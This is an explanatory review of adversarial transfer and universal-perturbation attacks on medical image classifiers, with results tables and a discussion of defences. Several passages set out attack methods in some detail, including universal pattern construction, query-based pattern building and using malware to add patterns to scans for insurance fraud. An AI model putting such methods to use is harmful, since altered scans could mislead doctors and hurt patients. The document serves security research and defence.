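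The surrogate should be built using only information that a real outsider could get. If the hospital trained its classifier on private photographs, the surrogate has to be trained on photographs of other patients. Reports of transfer attacks should list what the surrogate and the classifier have in common, including design, starting weights, training data and image preparation, and give a separate result for each pair of networks. They should also give separate results for healthy eyes that are referred because of the attack and diseased eyes that are cleared because of it, since a single success rate doesn't show which patients would be harmed.

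## What must the attacker's model share with the target?

An attacker's model, called the surrogate, can share its design, starting weights and training data with the target. An outsider can guess a popular design and download ImageNet weights, but usually can't get a hospital's private images. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each of these three factors matters to a transfer attack. Earlier studies couldn't separate their effects because the surrogates and targets had the same training data and the same type of starting weights.

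### The experiment

Bortsova and colleagues used three public collections: 88,702 retinal photographs labelled referable or not, 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with any of 14 findings or none, and 327,680 small patches of lymph-node slides, some containing breast cancer that has spread. The AUC for the X-rays is an average over the labels.

After test images were set aside, the remaining patients were divided at random into two equal groups. All of a patient's images went into the same group, so a surrogate trained on one group had no images of patients from the other in its training data. Dividing the images instead could have put a patient's left eye in one group and right eye in the other.

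They trained two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD at a budget of 2.55 grey levels. The AUCs below are averages over both attacks and both designs unless a single attack or design is named. At this budget, their shuffled perturbations lowered the average AUC of networks trained from random starting weights by at most 0.01 on any collection.

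### Starting weights

To isolate the effect of the starting weights, the researchers trained every network on the same group of patients. Some copies started from ImageNet weights, and each of the others started from a different set of random weights.

| Designs | Target started from | Surrogate started from | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
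| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
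| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When the attacker's model and the target had the same design and both used ImageNet weights, the attack completely reversed the retinal classifier's ranking, so even a white-box attack could not have lowered the AUC further. Finlayson and colleagues' transfer attack on retinal photographs had the same advantages and was similarly damaging.

An attack can do harm even when the attacker's model and the target don't share starting weights. When both retinal networks started from random weights, the AUC still fell from 0.86 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

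The attacker did worst on retinal photographs when the target was pre-trained but the surrogate was trained from scratch. The target's AUC then fell only from 0.94 to 0.80, or to 0.86 if the two models also had different designs. But pre-training is so common in medical imaging that few attackers would train a surrogate from scratch.

The mismatch protected X-ray classifiers much less. Perturbations made on a surrogate with random starting weights cut the pre-trained X-ray classifier's AUC from 0.78 to 0.55. When the surrogate and target had different designs, such perturbations did more damage to pre-trained targets (AUC 0.59) than to targets with random starting weights (0.64). Bortsova and colleagues' supplementary results for individual networks show that this difference comes only from DenseNet-121 targets, so it is weak evidence that pre-training makes X-ray classifiers easier to fool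 in general.

### Why pathology went the other way

On lymph-node patches, the attack was weaker when the attacker's and the target's networks were both pre-trained on ImageNet. The target's AUC fell to 0.61 when both started from ImageNet weights and to 0.41 when both started from random weights. The same pattern held for Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 and for both attack methods, so averaging doesn't explain it.

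Bortsova and colleagues note that pre-training helped attackers most on the image types where it most improved the classifier. It raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for retinal photographs and 0.03 for X-rays, but did not raise it for lymph-node patches. They reason that a network that gains a lot from pre-training has kept much of what it learned from photographs, and so has more in common with other pre-trained networks.

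This is plausible, but with only three collections, two unrelated rankings would still agree one time in six. The argument also explains only why pre-training might fail to help an attacker in pathology, not why the attacks there became clearly weaker.

In their supplement, Bortsova and colleagues report that the surrogate's starting weights hardly mattered for Inception-v3 on lymph-node patches. The pre-trained target was harder to fool whichever surrogate they used. Its AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.72, while the other target's fell to between 0.44 and 0.50.

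With DenseNet-121, matching the starting weights did help. The pre-trained target fell to 0.50 under FGSM when the surrogate was also pre-trained, but only to 0.71 when it wasn't. So a shared starting point can help an attacker in pathology as well, but something else about the pre-trained networks made them harder to fool, and the experiments don't show what it was.

### Identical weights or retained features?

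Bortsova and colleagues suggest two ways pre-training could make networks vulnerable to each other's perturbations. One is that two copies of the same design start fine-tuning with identical weights, which may stay similar. The other is that both networks keep features they learned from photographs, such as detectors for edges or textures, so a perturbation that disrupts these features in one network also disrupts them in the other.

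Identical weights can't explain transfer between different designs, because Inception-v3's weights don't fit into DenseNet-121. Retained features can. Comparing the two kinds of pair therefore gives a rough idea of how much each explanation contributes:

| Drop in AUC under attack when both networks are pre-trained instead of both random | Same design | Different designs |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.44 − 0.00 = 0.44 | 0.55 − 0.24 = 0.31 |
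| Chest X-ray | 0.48 − 0.31 = 0.17 | 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14 |

Most of the effect remains when the networks can't have identical starting weights, which favours retained features as the explanation. The estimate is crude, partly because an AUC can't fall below zero, so the retinal figure for the same design may be too small.

Identical starting weights probably matter as well. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), whose experiments included chest X-rays, reports that networks fine-tuned from the same weights make similar mistakes and end up with similar features and weights, while networks that start from different random weights do not. But the pre-trained networks shared both their starting weights and the features learned from photographs, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations either.

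A better test would be to pre-train two models of the same design on ImageNet from different random weights, then fine-tune both on retinal photographs. The models would have learned from the same images but never shared weights. If attacks transferred between them as well as they do between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, the features retained from ImageNet would be enough for attacks to transfer.

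Neither explanation covers networks that both start from random weights. The training data may partly explain why perturbations transfer between them. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) started two networks from unrelated random weights and measured the angle between their perturbations after each training step. The perturbations began to line up within the first few steps, before either network had become more accurate.

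The surrogate's design also made a large difference. With random starting weights, switching from the target's design to the other design raised the AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.55 for retinal photographs, from 0.48 to 0.64 for X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.71 for lymph-node patches. In pathology, matching the target's design helped the attacker more than any other factor in the table.

A real attacker would also have to guess how the target's developers prepared the images and trained the model. A review, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, notes that training choices such as dropout or a different loss function can make a surrogate's gradients less like the target's. Bortsova and colleagues used the same image preparation and training for the surrogate and the target, so their attacks may be stronger than an outsider's.

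### Training on other patients

In the next experiment, Bortsova and colleagues trained the target on one group of patients and gave the attacker only images from the other group. All the networks started from random weights. Without an attack, the targets had AUCs of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.87.

| Designs | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Target's own patients | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
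| Same | Other patients, about as many images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Other patients, about half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Target's own patients | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other patients, about as many images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Other patients, about half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Training the attacker's model on images from other patients weakened the attack on all three collections when the attacker's and target models had the same design, but made a clear difference only for retinal photographs when the designs differed.

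The retinal average combines different results for the two architectures. Bortsova and colleagues report that Inception-v3 targets were much better protected when the surrogate was trained on other patients' images instead of the target's, with the AUC under FGSM rising from 0.29 to 0.54. DenseNet-121 targets gained no protection from this change, as their AUC with a DenseNet surrogate stayed at 0.45 under FGSM and fell slightly under PGD, from 0.53 to 0.51. Keeping the training images private would not have protected this network against either attack.

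Halving the surrogate's training set raised the DenseNet target's AUC to 0.76 under both attacks. For this network, the number of images mattered far more than their source. One likely reason is that the smaller set produced a poor surrogate. Retinal networks trained from random weights on only 3,906 photographs reached an average AUC of 0.61, so a surrogate trained on 19,514 may have only partly learned the task. An attacker could probably fix this by pre-training the surrogate.

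On lymph-node patches, surrogates trained on fewer images sometimes produced stronger attacks. FGSM perturbations from a DenseNet surrogate trained on the same patients as the Inception target cut the target's AUC to 0.72, while those from a surrogate trained on half as many images from other patients cut it to 0.64. Each setting used only one surrogate, so chance variation in training could explain a difference of this size, as well as small gaps elsewhere in the table.

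### When the target has few images

To simulate a hospital with few labelled images, Bortsova and colleagues trained target models on a tenth of one group of images, which came to 3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 lymph-node patches. The attacker had all of the other group, about ten times as many images.

| Starting weights of both networks | Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
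|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | Surrogate of the same design | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Surrogate of the other design | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random | None | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random | Surrogate of the same design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random | Surrogate of the other design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The pre-trained retinal classifier's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, although the attacker had no images of any patient in the classifier's training data. When the attacker used PGD and both models were DenseNet-121, the AUC fell to 0.01. Sharing a design and starting weights was enough for the attack to work on retinal photographs. The AUCs of the X-ray and lymph-node classifiers fell much less, so keeping training images private may protect some kinds of classifier better than others.

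The attack barely affected the retinal networks that started from random weights, but this isn't a good reason to train networks that way, because their AUC of 0.61 is too low for screening. These networks had learned little about retinopathy, so a surrogate that had learned the task properly would have had little in common with them.

In eye care, small hospitals need pre-training to get a useful classifier, but pre-training also exposes the classifier to attacks from anyone who downloads the same weights.

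Bortsova and colleagues didn't test a pre-trained target with a full-size training set against a pre-trained surrogate trained on data from other patients. A commercial retinal product would probably be more like such a target than like any of the networks in these two tables.

### One collection split in two is not two hospitals

A real second hospital would have different cameras and patients, and its doctors might distinguish mild from moderate retinopathy differently. These differences would tend to make a surrogate less like the target, so the experiment probably underestimates how much private data protects the target.

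However, an outsider attacking a hospital's classifier could pool several public collections and train on far more images than the hospital has. The halving experiment suggests this would help the attack on retinal photographs.

A brief search found no attacks between classifiers from two real hospitals or from two separate public collections. Li and colleagues, who developed the attack on diseased areas of skin and retinal images, note that differences in training data can weaken transfer. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by training a surrogate on one country's public retinal photographs, using it to attack a classifier trained on another country's, and comparing the result with an attack between classifiers trained on two halves of the second collection.

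### Attackers inside a shared training project

Federated learning provides some indirect evidence. In this method, hospitals train a model together without exchanging images. A central server sends each hospital the current model, each hospital trains it further on its own patients, and the server averages the returned weights:

$$w_{new} = \sum_k p_k\, w_k.$$

Here $w_k$ are the weights from hospital $k$, and $p_k$ is that hospital's share of all the training images. The server then sends out the average, and the cycle repeats.

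A dishonest hospital in such a project receives the model itself. If every hospital uses the final averaged model, the attack is white-box. It becomes a transfer attack only if the other hospitals adapt the model to their own patients, the attacker leaves early, or the attacker can't extract the weights from the software.

In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) simulated three hospitals by dividing up public collections of brain MRI scans and lymph-node patches. All three hospitals trained the same small convolutional network for 50 rounds, and each took a turn as the attacker with 100 test images. With 40 steps of PGD, the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changed) was 33.0% for meningioma and 63.8% for glioma, both brain tumours, and 82.3% for lymph-node patches. These averages cover all three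 hospitals, apparently including the attacker's own, so they overstate transfer. The glioma model was right on only 61.8% of unaltered images, so some of the changed labels may have been corrections.

Darzi and colleagues also took only the altered images that had fooled the attacker's own model and tested them on the other hospitals' models. Between 75% and 91% of these images fooled those models too. An attacker who can choose which images to submit, such as a fraudulent clinic deciding which claims to file, should therefore have a much higher success rate than the averages.

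Darzi, Dubost and colleagues continued this work in *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (2023). Their attacker kept a running perturbation, updated it on the shared model in each of the last ten rounds, and then started a new attack from it. One more step gave average fooling rates of 63.9% for meningioma, 70.6% for glioma and 90.9% for lymph-node patches. Across a range of step sizes, the attacks fooled the other hospitals' models on roughly 40% to 60% of images.

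The comparison isn't quite fair to ordinary PGD. The budget was 0.05 but each step was only 0.001, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.04 from its random starting point, and 20 steps by at most 0.02. More or larger steps might have closed much of the gap. The saved perturbation also didn't always help. On lymph-node patches, it lowered the success rate of preselected FGSM images from 90.7% to about 85%.

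These attacks were run between parts of a public collection, with one network design and an attacker who had seen the shared weights. They show what an insider might do, but provide little evidence about what an outsider at another hospital could do.

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five federated hospitals that all used the same public image encoder, CLIP. The hospitals kept the encoder frozen, so training changed only the part that turns its output into a diagnosis. The attacker had full access to the model at one hospital, so the study doesn't measure transfer. But in a real project of this kind, an outsider could download most of the target's image-processing network.

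### Evidence from everyday images

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, tested more realistic outsiders on everyday images. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 participants, who trained a shared model. A few participants trained honestly, then left with their own images but no copy of the model. They trained a surrogate on those images and used it to attack the shared model. With images from five participants, 70% of the perturbations that fooled the surrogate also fooled the shared model. With images from seven, the rate was 80%. These rates count only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack.

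Federated training gave some protection against perturbations from a conventionally trained surrogate, which fooled another conventional network 91.5% of the time but a federated one 71.9% of the time. When the surrogate had also gone through federated training, the rate was 99.8%. An attacker might overcome this protection by dividing a set of images among imaginary participants and using federated training for the surrogate.

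Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to derive how similar two participants' data must be. Let $\ell_A$ be the loss of an altered image $x'$ on the attacker's model and $\ell_V$ its loss on the victim's. If the two losses are close, an attack that works on one model should work on the other. Written with the measure of distance used in their experiments, the result has roughly this form:

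$$|\ell_A(x') - \ell_V(x')| \le K \sum_c |p_A(c) - p_V(c)|.$$

The sum compares how common each class $c$ is in the two sets of training data, and $K$ depends on quantities such as the learning rate and the size of the gradients. If 30% of one hospital's retinal photographs are referable and 10% of another's are, the sum is $|0.3-0.1| + |0.7-0.9| = 0.4$. If both hospitals had the same share of referable photographs, the sum would be zero.

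The result's derivation assumes that images within each class look alike for every participant, so a diseased retina would look the same through every camera. This leaves out the variation that may matter most between hospitals. The result is also only an upper limit on the difference, so a large sum doesn't prove that an attack will fail.

In tests on small photographs, Xiong and colleagues found that differences in class mix between participants correlated moderately with differences in loss. But at a budget of 8/255, transfer attacks cut the accuracy of undefended models below 1%, whether the participants had similar or very different class mixes. Adversarial training helped, but less when the mixes differed. On CIFAR-10, the best defence kept about 80% to 85% accuracy under attack with similar mixes and about 50% to 57% with different ones.

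Differences in class mix therefore do little to protect participants who have trained from a common model. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that even separately built large pathology models can be vulnerable to the same perturbation.

### Should developers avoid standard parts and keep quiet?

Bortsova and colleagues recommend making it harder to build a good surrogate. Their advice is for deployed systems whose users have both a reason to manipulate the output and a chance of doing so unnoticed. They suggest that developers of such systems:

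- consider a custom design instead of a popular one, random starting weights instead of ImageNet weights, and less reliance on public training data;
- withhold the design, the starting weights, the names of any public collections used for training, and details of the patients and scanners in the training data.

They recommend these steps only alongside explicit defences, and would avoid standard parts only if doing so doesn't significantly reduce performance. They also want developers to keep publishing how they tested the system and on what data.

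The loss of accuracy without pre-training is clearest for retinal photographs. The pre-trained classifier ranks 6% of diseased-healthy pairs in the wrong order (an AUC of 0.94), compared with 14% without pre-training. With the small training set, omitting pre-training raises the error from 12% to 39%. No clinic should accept that loss to protect against an attack that nobody has yet reported. Raghu and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they trained a retinal network on a large collection, so a developer with plenty of images might lose very little accuracy.

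The benefit of skipping pre-training depends on what the attacker guesses about the target, and a careful developer should assume a good guess. For retinal networks of the same design, the best surrogate reduced the AUC to 0.00 with pre-training and 0.44 without it. For X-rays the figures were 0.31 and 0.48. Random starting weights were better in both cases, but even these classifiers ranked patients no better than chance. In pathology, skipping pre-training made the attack more effective, as the best surrogate cut the AUC to 0.61 with pre-training and 0.41 without it. Skipping pre-training helped most where it also reduced performance most, a trade-off that Bortsova and colleagues acknowledge.

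Minagi and colleagues go further and call transfer learning from photographs a "security hole". Their attacks used the target's gradients, so they support that claim less than the comparisons above do.

Keeping a model's details secret does not reduce its accuracy, but the details may not stay secret. Two recent works suggest that the most important detail to hide is the backbone, the pre-trained network the developer started from. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on the backbone alone were nearly as effective as white-box attacks and transferred better than a strong query attack. A related thesis, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), compared such perturbations with ones from surrogates that had the same backbone and nearly all the same training settings as the target. On average,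 the backbone-only perturbations worked at least as well. Hiding the training settings would therefore achieve little if an attacker could identify the backbone.

Identifying the target's architecture may not take much effort. Developers choose from a limited number of popular networks, and an attacker can compute one perturbation against several of them at once. The attack can also work when the attacker guesses the wrong architecture. When one model was Inception-v3 and the other was DenseNet-121, both pre-trained, it cut the retinal AUC from 0.94 to 0.24.

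Withholding details about the training data has a drawback that Bortsova and colleagues don't discuss. A hospital choosing a classifier needs to know whether it was trained on data from patients and scanners like its own. Published test results partly answer this, but only for the groups the developer tested. Developers could give the details to regulators and buyers in confidence, though some of the people most likely to commit fraud work for the buyers.

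Openness also lets outsiders find weaknesses. Bortsova and colleagues published their code and all their trained models. This is consistent with their advice because none of these networks was meant for use on patients. If every developer of a deployed system kept its design secret, independent researchers would have to test substitutes and guess how well the results applied to the real systems.

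Keeping the final weights and private training images confidential is much easier to justify, because hospitals already have to protect patients' images and few users need the weights. Keeping them confidential rules out the simplest white-box attacks and weakens transfer attacks on many of the networks tested.

### Keeping the benefits of pre-training

Other methods try to keep the accuracy that pre-training brings without the shared weakness. *Renofeation* (2020) starts a network from random weights and trains it to reproduce the pre-trained network's features, with noise added during training. The paper reports that the resulting network is about as accurate as a fine-tuned one and resists attacks built on the pre-trained network about as well as one trained from scratch. This could suit a small hospital, though attacks built on a surrogate trained with the same method would be a harder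 test.

Developers could also start from a network that has already had adversarial training. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, studied methods that fine-tune only a small part of a network. When they started from an ordinary pre-trained network, the fine-tuned network was fragile or much less robust, even if fine-tuning included adversarial training. When they started from a robust pre-trained network, training only the final layer preserved much of the robustness.

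Bortsova and colleagues see reasons for and against expecting fine-tuning from a robust network to stop transfer attacks. A robust network has learned to resist perturbations on a large and varied set of images, and might keep some of that resistance after fine-tuning. But if hospitals all downloaded the same robust network, their classifiers would again share a starting point, which an attacker could also download.

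## Can an attack be built without any medical images?

In the medical transfer attacks described so far, the attacker trained a surrogate on medical images. Researchers have also tried two ways to build an attack without such images. An attacker who has the medical model can feed it everyday photographs and compute a perturbation from its gradients, which is situation (c) in the table of four situations. An attacker who doesn't have the medical model can compute the perturbation on a model trained only on everyday photographs, which is situation (a).

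### Building one pattern for many images

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image, and one computed for a photograph of a dog may not work on an X-ray. An attacker who has only photographs needs a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed how to build one in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016).

The attacker starts with a blank pattern $v$ and a collection of images. They add $v$ to the first image and check whether the network's label changes. If it does, they move on to the next image. If it doesn't, they find the smallest extra change $\Delta v$ that would change the label and add it to the pattern:

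$$v \leftarrow P_{\xi}(v + \Delta v).$$

The function $P_{\xi}$ trims the pattern whenever it exceeds the allowed size $\xi$. The attacker goes through the collection, several times if necessary, until the fooling rate (the share of images whose label changes) is high enough.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to build a universal pattern for each of six networks, changing no pixel by more than 10 grey levels. On new photographs, each pattern fooled its own network between 77.8% and 93.7% of the time. A pattern built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per ImageNet class, still fooled one network on more than 30% of new photographs. Each pattern also fooled the other five networks, at rates between 39.2% and 74.0%. Universal patterns can therefore transfer, at least between networks trained on the same photographs.

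### Universal patterns made from medical images

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) fine-tuned seven ImageNet networks for each of three tasks: sorting skin lesions into seven classes, sorting OCT scans of the retina into four, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. They built a pattern for each network from that network's training images and gradients, using FGSM for the small steps.

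They set the size of a pattern as a percentage of the size of an average image, where size means the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. For skin photographs of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, the average is 85,662. A 4% pattern therefore has a typical change per value of

$$\frac{0.04 \times 85{,}662}{\sqrt{299 \times 299 \times 3}} \approx 6.6 \text{ grey levels}.$$

The same calculation gives about 5.4 grey levels for X-rays at 4% and 3.0 for the darker OCT scans at 6%. Individual pixels can change by more. Hirano and colleagues describe the patterns as almost imperceptible.

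This table gives the fooling rate for each network, with the rate for a random pattern of the same size in brackets:

| Network | Skin, 4% | OCT, 6% | Chest X-ray, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 92.2% (14.1%) | 70.2% (1.0%) | 81.7% (2.4%) |
| VGG16 | 87.6% (4.9%) | 72.4% (0.2%) | 49.8% (2.2%) |
| VGG19 | 89.2% (5.2%) | 72.8% (0.4%) | 49.3% (3.9%) |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% (11.6%) | 71.2% (1.1%) | 72.6% (7.2%) |
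| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.5% (16.7%) | 69.6% (1.4%) | 78.0% (2.6%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% (12.0%) | 68.8% (1.3%) | 69.8% (3.9%) |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% (11.7%) | 50.3% (1.3%) | 67.6% (2.8%) |

The random patterns had little effect, so the arrangement of the pixel changes matters here too. The OCT rates are similar partly because there is a limit to how high they can go. On Inception-v3, the pattern made the model classify most scans as abnormal new blood vessels. A quarter of the test scans already belonged to that class, so a pattern that moves every scan into it can change only about 75% of the labels.

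The researchers tested each pattern in the table on the network it was made for, so every figure is a white-box result, and the similar failure rates across many designs aren't evidence of transfer. When they tried the Inception-v3 patterns on the other designs, the average fooling rates were about 45% for skin, 10% for X-rays and 2% for OCT. The OCT rate is hardly higher than random noise achieves. Patterns built to produce one chosen diagnosis didn't transfer at all.

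These networks shared their training images and all started from ImageNet weights, so they had more in common than an outside attacker could count on. Hirano and colleagues suspect that universal patterns transfer better between photograph classifiers because these models have many more classes and work in colour. The skin task fits that idea, since it was the only one in colour and had the most classes. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* suggests that large pathology models may be an exception.

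Hirano and colleagues also tried to make Inception-v3 more resistant by training it further on images with patterns added. In each round, they then built a new pattern against the retrained model. After five rounds, the fooling rate had dropped from 70.2% to 13.1% for OCT and from 81.7% to 46.7% for X-rays, but only from 92.2% to 82.1% for skin images.

### Replacing the scans with photographs

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto then tested whether the same method would work without the medical images. They took 100,000 photographs from ImageNet or another collection, Open Images, and built patterns by feeding the photographs to the fine-tuned medical networks. An X-ray classifier outputs "pneumonia" or "normal" even for a picture of a car, so the method always has a label to change and a gradient to follow.

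With changes capped at 4% of the brightest pixel, patterns made from photographs fooled Inception-v3 on about 80% of skin images and 50% of X-rays, compared with 92% and 82% for patterns made from medical images. On OCT scans, with a cap of 8%, or about 20 grey levels, patterns made from ImageNet photographs fooled it about 60% of the time and those from Open Images about 40%. The choice of photograph collection made little difference on skin images and X-rays. The network's design mattered most for skin images, where the rate was about 70% for ResNet-50 and between 30% and 50% for VGG16.

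For X-rays, the fooling rate stayed near 50% whatever the design. Minagi and colleagues trace this to the classifiers labelling about 80% of photographs as pneumonia. The algorithm is designed to change as many labels as possible, and it changes the most labels by pushing every photograph towards "normal". The resulting pattern changed nearly all the pneumonia X-rays to "normal" and left the labels of the normal ones unchanged. Half the test set was pneumonia and half was normal, so the fooling rate was about 50%.

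This probably isn't the whole explanation. VGG16 and VGG19 also stopped near 50% when Hirano and colleagues used a balanced set of real X-rays. A fixed pattern has to push some images one way and the rest the other way to do better than 50% on a balanced two-class task, and that may be harder with some networks.

A fraudster cares more about how the diagnosis changes than how often it changes. A pattern that hides pneumonia could harm patients, but a clinic that wants to bill for treating pneumonia needs a pattern that makes the model report pneumonia in patients who don't have it.

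### Choosing the wrong diagnosis

Minagi and colleagues therefore also built targeted patterns, which push every image towards one chosen label. The table shows the percentage of images that received this label after the researchers added a pattern made from ImageNet photographs, with the result for a random pattern in brackets:

| Chosen label | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
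| Skin: melanoma | 97.1 (14.5) | 96.0 (11.8) | 10.5 (8.8) |
| Skin: ordinary mole | 98.8 (64.1) | 96.2 (70.2) | 86.6 (73.3) |
| OCT: abnormal vessels | 99.2 (26.5) | 35.5 (26.1) | 98.3 (25.4) |
| OCT: normal | 98.2 (27.6) | 99.7 (29.3) | 92.3 (26.5) |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 60.0 (45.0) | 75.3 (46.1) | 72.3 (44.1) |
| X-ray: normal | 97.6 (55.7) | 100 (54.4) | 95.7 (54.8) |

Some of these percentages look better than they are, because many images had the chosen label to begin with. If $b$ is the rate with a random pattern and $R$ the rate with the computed one, the net share of the remaining images that the attack moved is

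$$\frac{R - b}{1 - b}.$$

For pneumonia on Inception-v3, this is $(0.60 - 0.45)/0.55$, or about 27%. On VGG16, it is about 50% for both pneumonia and ordinary moles, even though the rate for moles in the table is 86.6%.

The melanoma row is the closest to the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined. After the attack, two networks classified nearly every lesion as melanoma, while VGG16 was hardly affected. (The paper's text attributes this last result to ResNet-50, but its table shows that it was VGG16.) A pattern made from skin images did make VGG16 label 97.6% of lesions as melanoma, so the attack failed on VGG16 because its pattern was made from photographs rather than skin images.

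Minagi and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack does poorly when the network already gives most photographs the chosen label, because the algorithm then rarely updates the pattern. This explanation fits the pneumonia results. They also apply it to normal OCT scans, but those attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time. They don't explain the two worst failures, melanoma on VGG16 and abnormal vessels on ResNet-50.

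### Is pre-training the reason photographs work?

A network that started from ImageNet weights might react to photographs and scans in similar ways, which would explain why one can stand in for the other. To test this, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 from random weights on each task and built new patterns, doubling the allowed size. The fooling rates were:

| Images and pattern size | Pattern from medical images | Pattern from ImageNet photographs | Random pattern |
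|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, 8% | 92.7% | 50.0% | 7.3% |
| OCT, 16% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Chest X-ray, 8% | 45.9% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

The skin result supports the explanation well. The photograph pattern had almost nine-tenths of the medical pattern's fooling rate on the pre-trained network, but only a little over half on the network trained from scratch, even at twice the size.

The other two results are less clear. On X-rays, both kinds of pattern were much weaker against the network trained from scratch. The photograph pattern's rate fell modestly relative to the medical pattern's, from about three-fifths of it to about half. On OCT scans, photograph patterns worked as well as medical ones against the network without pre-training. This is weak evidence because both had reached the 75% ceiling and could change a pixel by up to 40 grey levels, which a person would probably see.

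Training from scratch lowered accuracy only on the skin task, from 87.7% to 79.2%. It also took six times as many passes through the training images.

### What photographs save the attacker

All these attacks used the medical model's own gradients, so they belong to situation (c) and aren't evidence of transfer. The weak transfer in the earlier study by Hirano and colleagues gives little reason to expect the photograph patterns to work on somebody else's classifier.

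Some attackers have access to the model. Minagi and colleagues give the example of COVID-Net, an open-source network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. But such an attacker could usually find medical images too. The skin, OCT and X-ray images in these experiments all came from public collections, and patterns made from them mostly worked better than patterns made from photographs. Photographs would be more useful against a classifier for a rare disease or an unusual scanner, where no public images exist.

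A universal pattern is also easier to use in an attack, wherever it came from. An intruder with malware on a scanner's workstation could store the pattern there and add it to every X-ray that passes through. The malware wouldn't need a copy of the network or time to run 20 steps of PGD on each image.

### Building a pattern from queries

*Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) describes an attack that doesn't need gradients. The program starts with a blank pattern and adds a faint, smooth wave chosen at random. It then sends the model every image in a collection with the new pattern added. If the model's total confidence in its original answers has fallen, the program keeps the wave. Otherwise it tries subtracting the wave, and if that doesn't lower the confidence either, it picks another one. It stops after 5,000 waves, or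 earlier if it has changed the model's label for every image.

At 4%, the patterns fooled three pre-trained networks on 72% to 79% of skin images and 42% to 52% of X-rays. On OCT scans, with a cap of about 20 grey levels, the rates were 45% to 75%. Random patterns fooled the networks on less than 14% of images in every test. The X-ray rate again stopped near 50%, but this time the pattern made the networks classify most X-rays as "pneumonia".

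Targeted patterns worked well when the chosen label was a serious disease. They made models label 92% to 98% of X-rays "pneumonia", compared with 42% to 49% under random patterns, and 61% to 81% of skin lesions "melanoma", compared with about 10% under random patterns. Targeted patterns meant to get OCT scans labeled "normal" did no better than random ones.

These are query attacks, so they don't show transfer either. They also used medical images (1,000 skin photographs, 800 OCT scans or 200 X-rays). With only 100 skin photographs, the fooling rate was above 50% for two of the networks and about 30% for ResNet-50. Minagi and colleagues think non-medical photographs could replace the medical images in a query attack too, but they didn't test this.

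The number of queries is the main obstacle. Testing a wave once on 1,000 images takes 1,000 queries, so testing 5,000 waves takes 5 to 10 million, depending on how often the program has to try both directions. Koga and Takemoto argue that this matters little, because the attacker can reuse the finished pattern on any number of images. That is reasonable if the attacker has bought the software and can run it at home, but not for the clinic with the mole photograph, which can query the insurer's model only by filing claims.

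### A gap in eye care

Two searches found no universal perturbation that had been tested on photographs of the retina. This gap is easy to miss because Hirano and colleagues call their OCT task "referable diabetic retinopathy", but OCT shows the retina in cross-section. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, uses their work as its example of a universal perturbation. The study of retinal photographs described in the review used FGSM and speckle noise instead.

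In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers of retinal photographs by altering the exposure while keeping the photographs natural-looking. They report that the altered photographs transferred well between networks, but they appear to have computed a new change for each photograph, so they did not test an attack built without medical images. This gap matters because, in the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, shared ImageNet weights helped the attacker most on retinal photographs.

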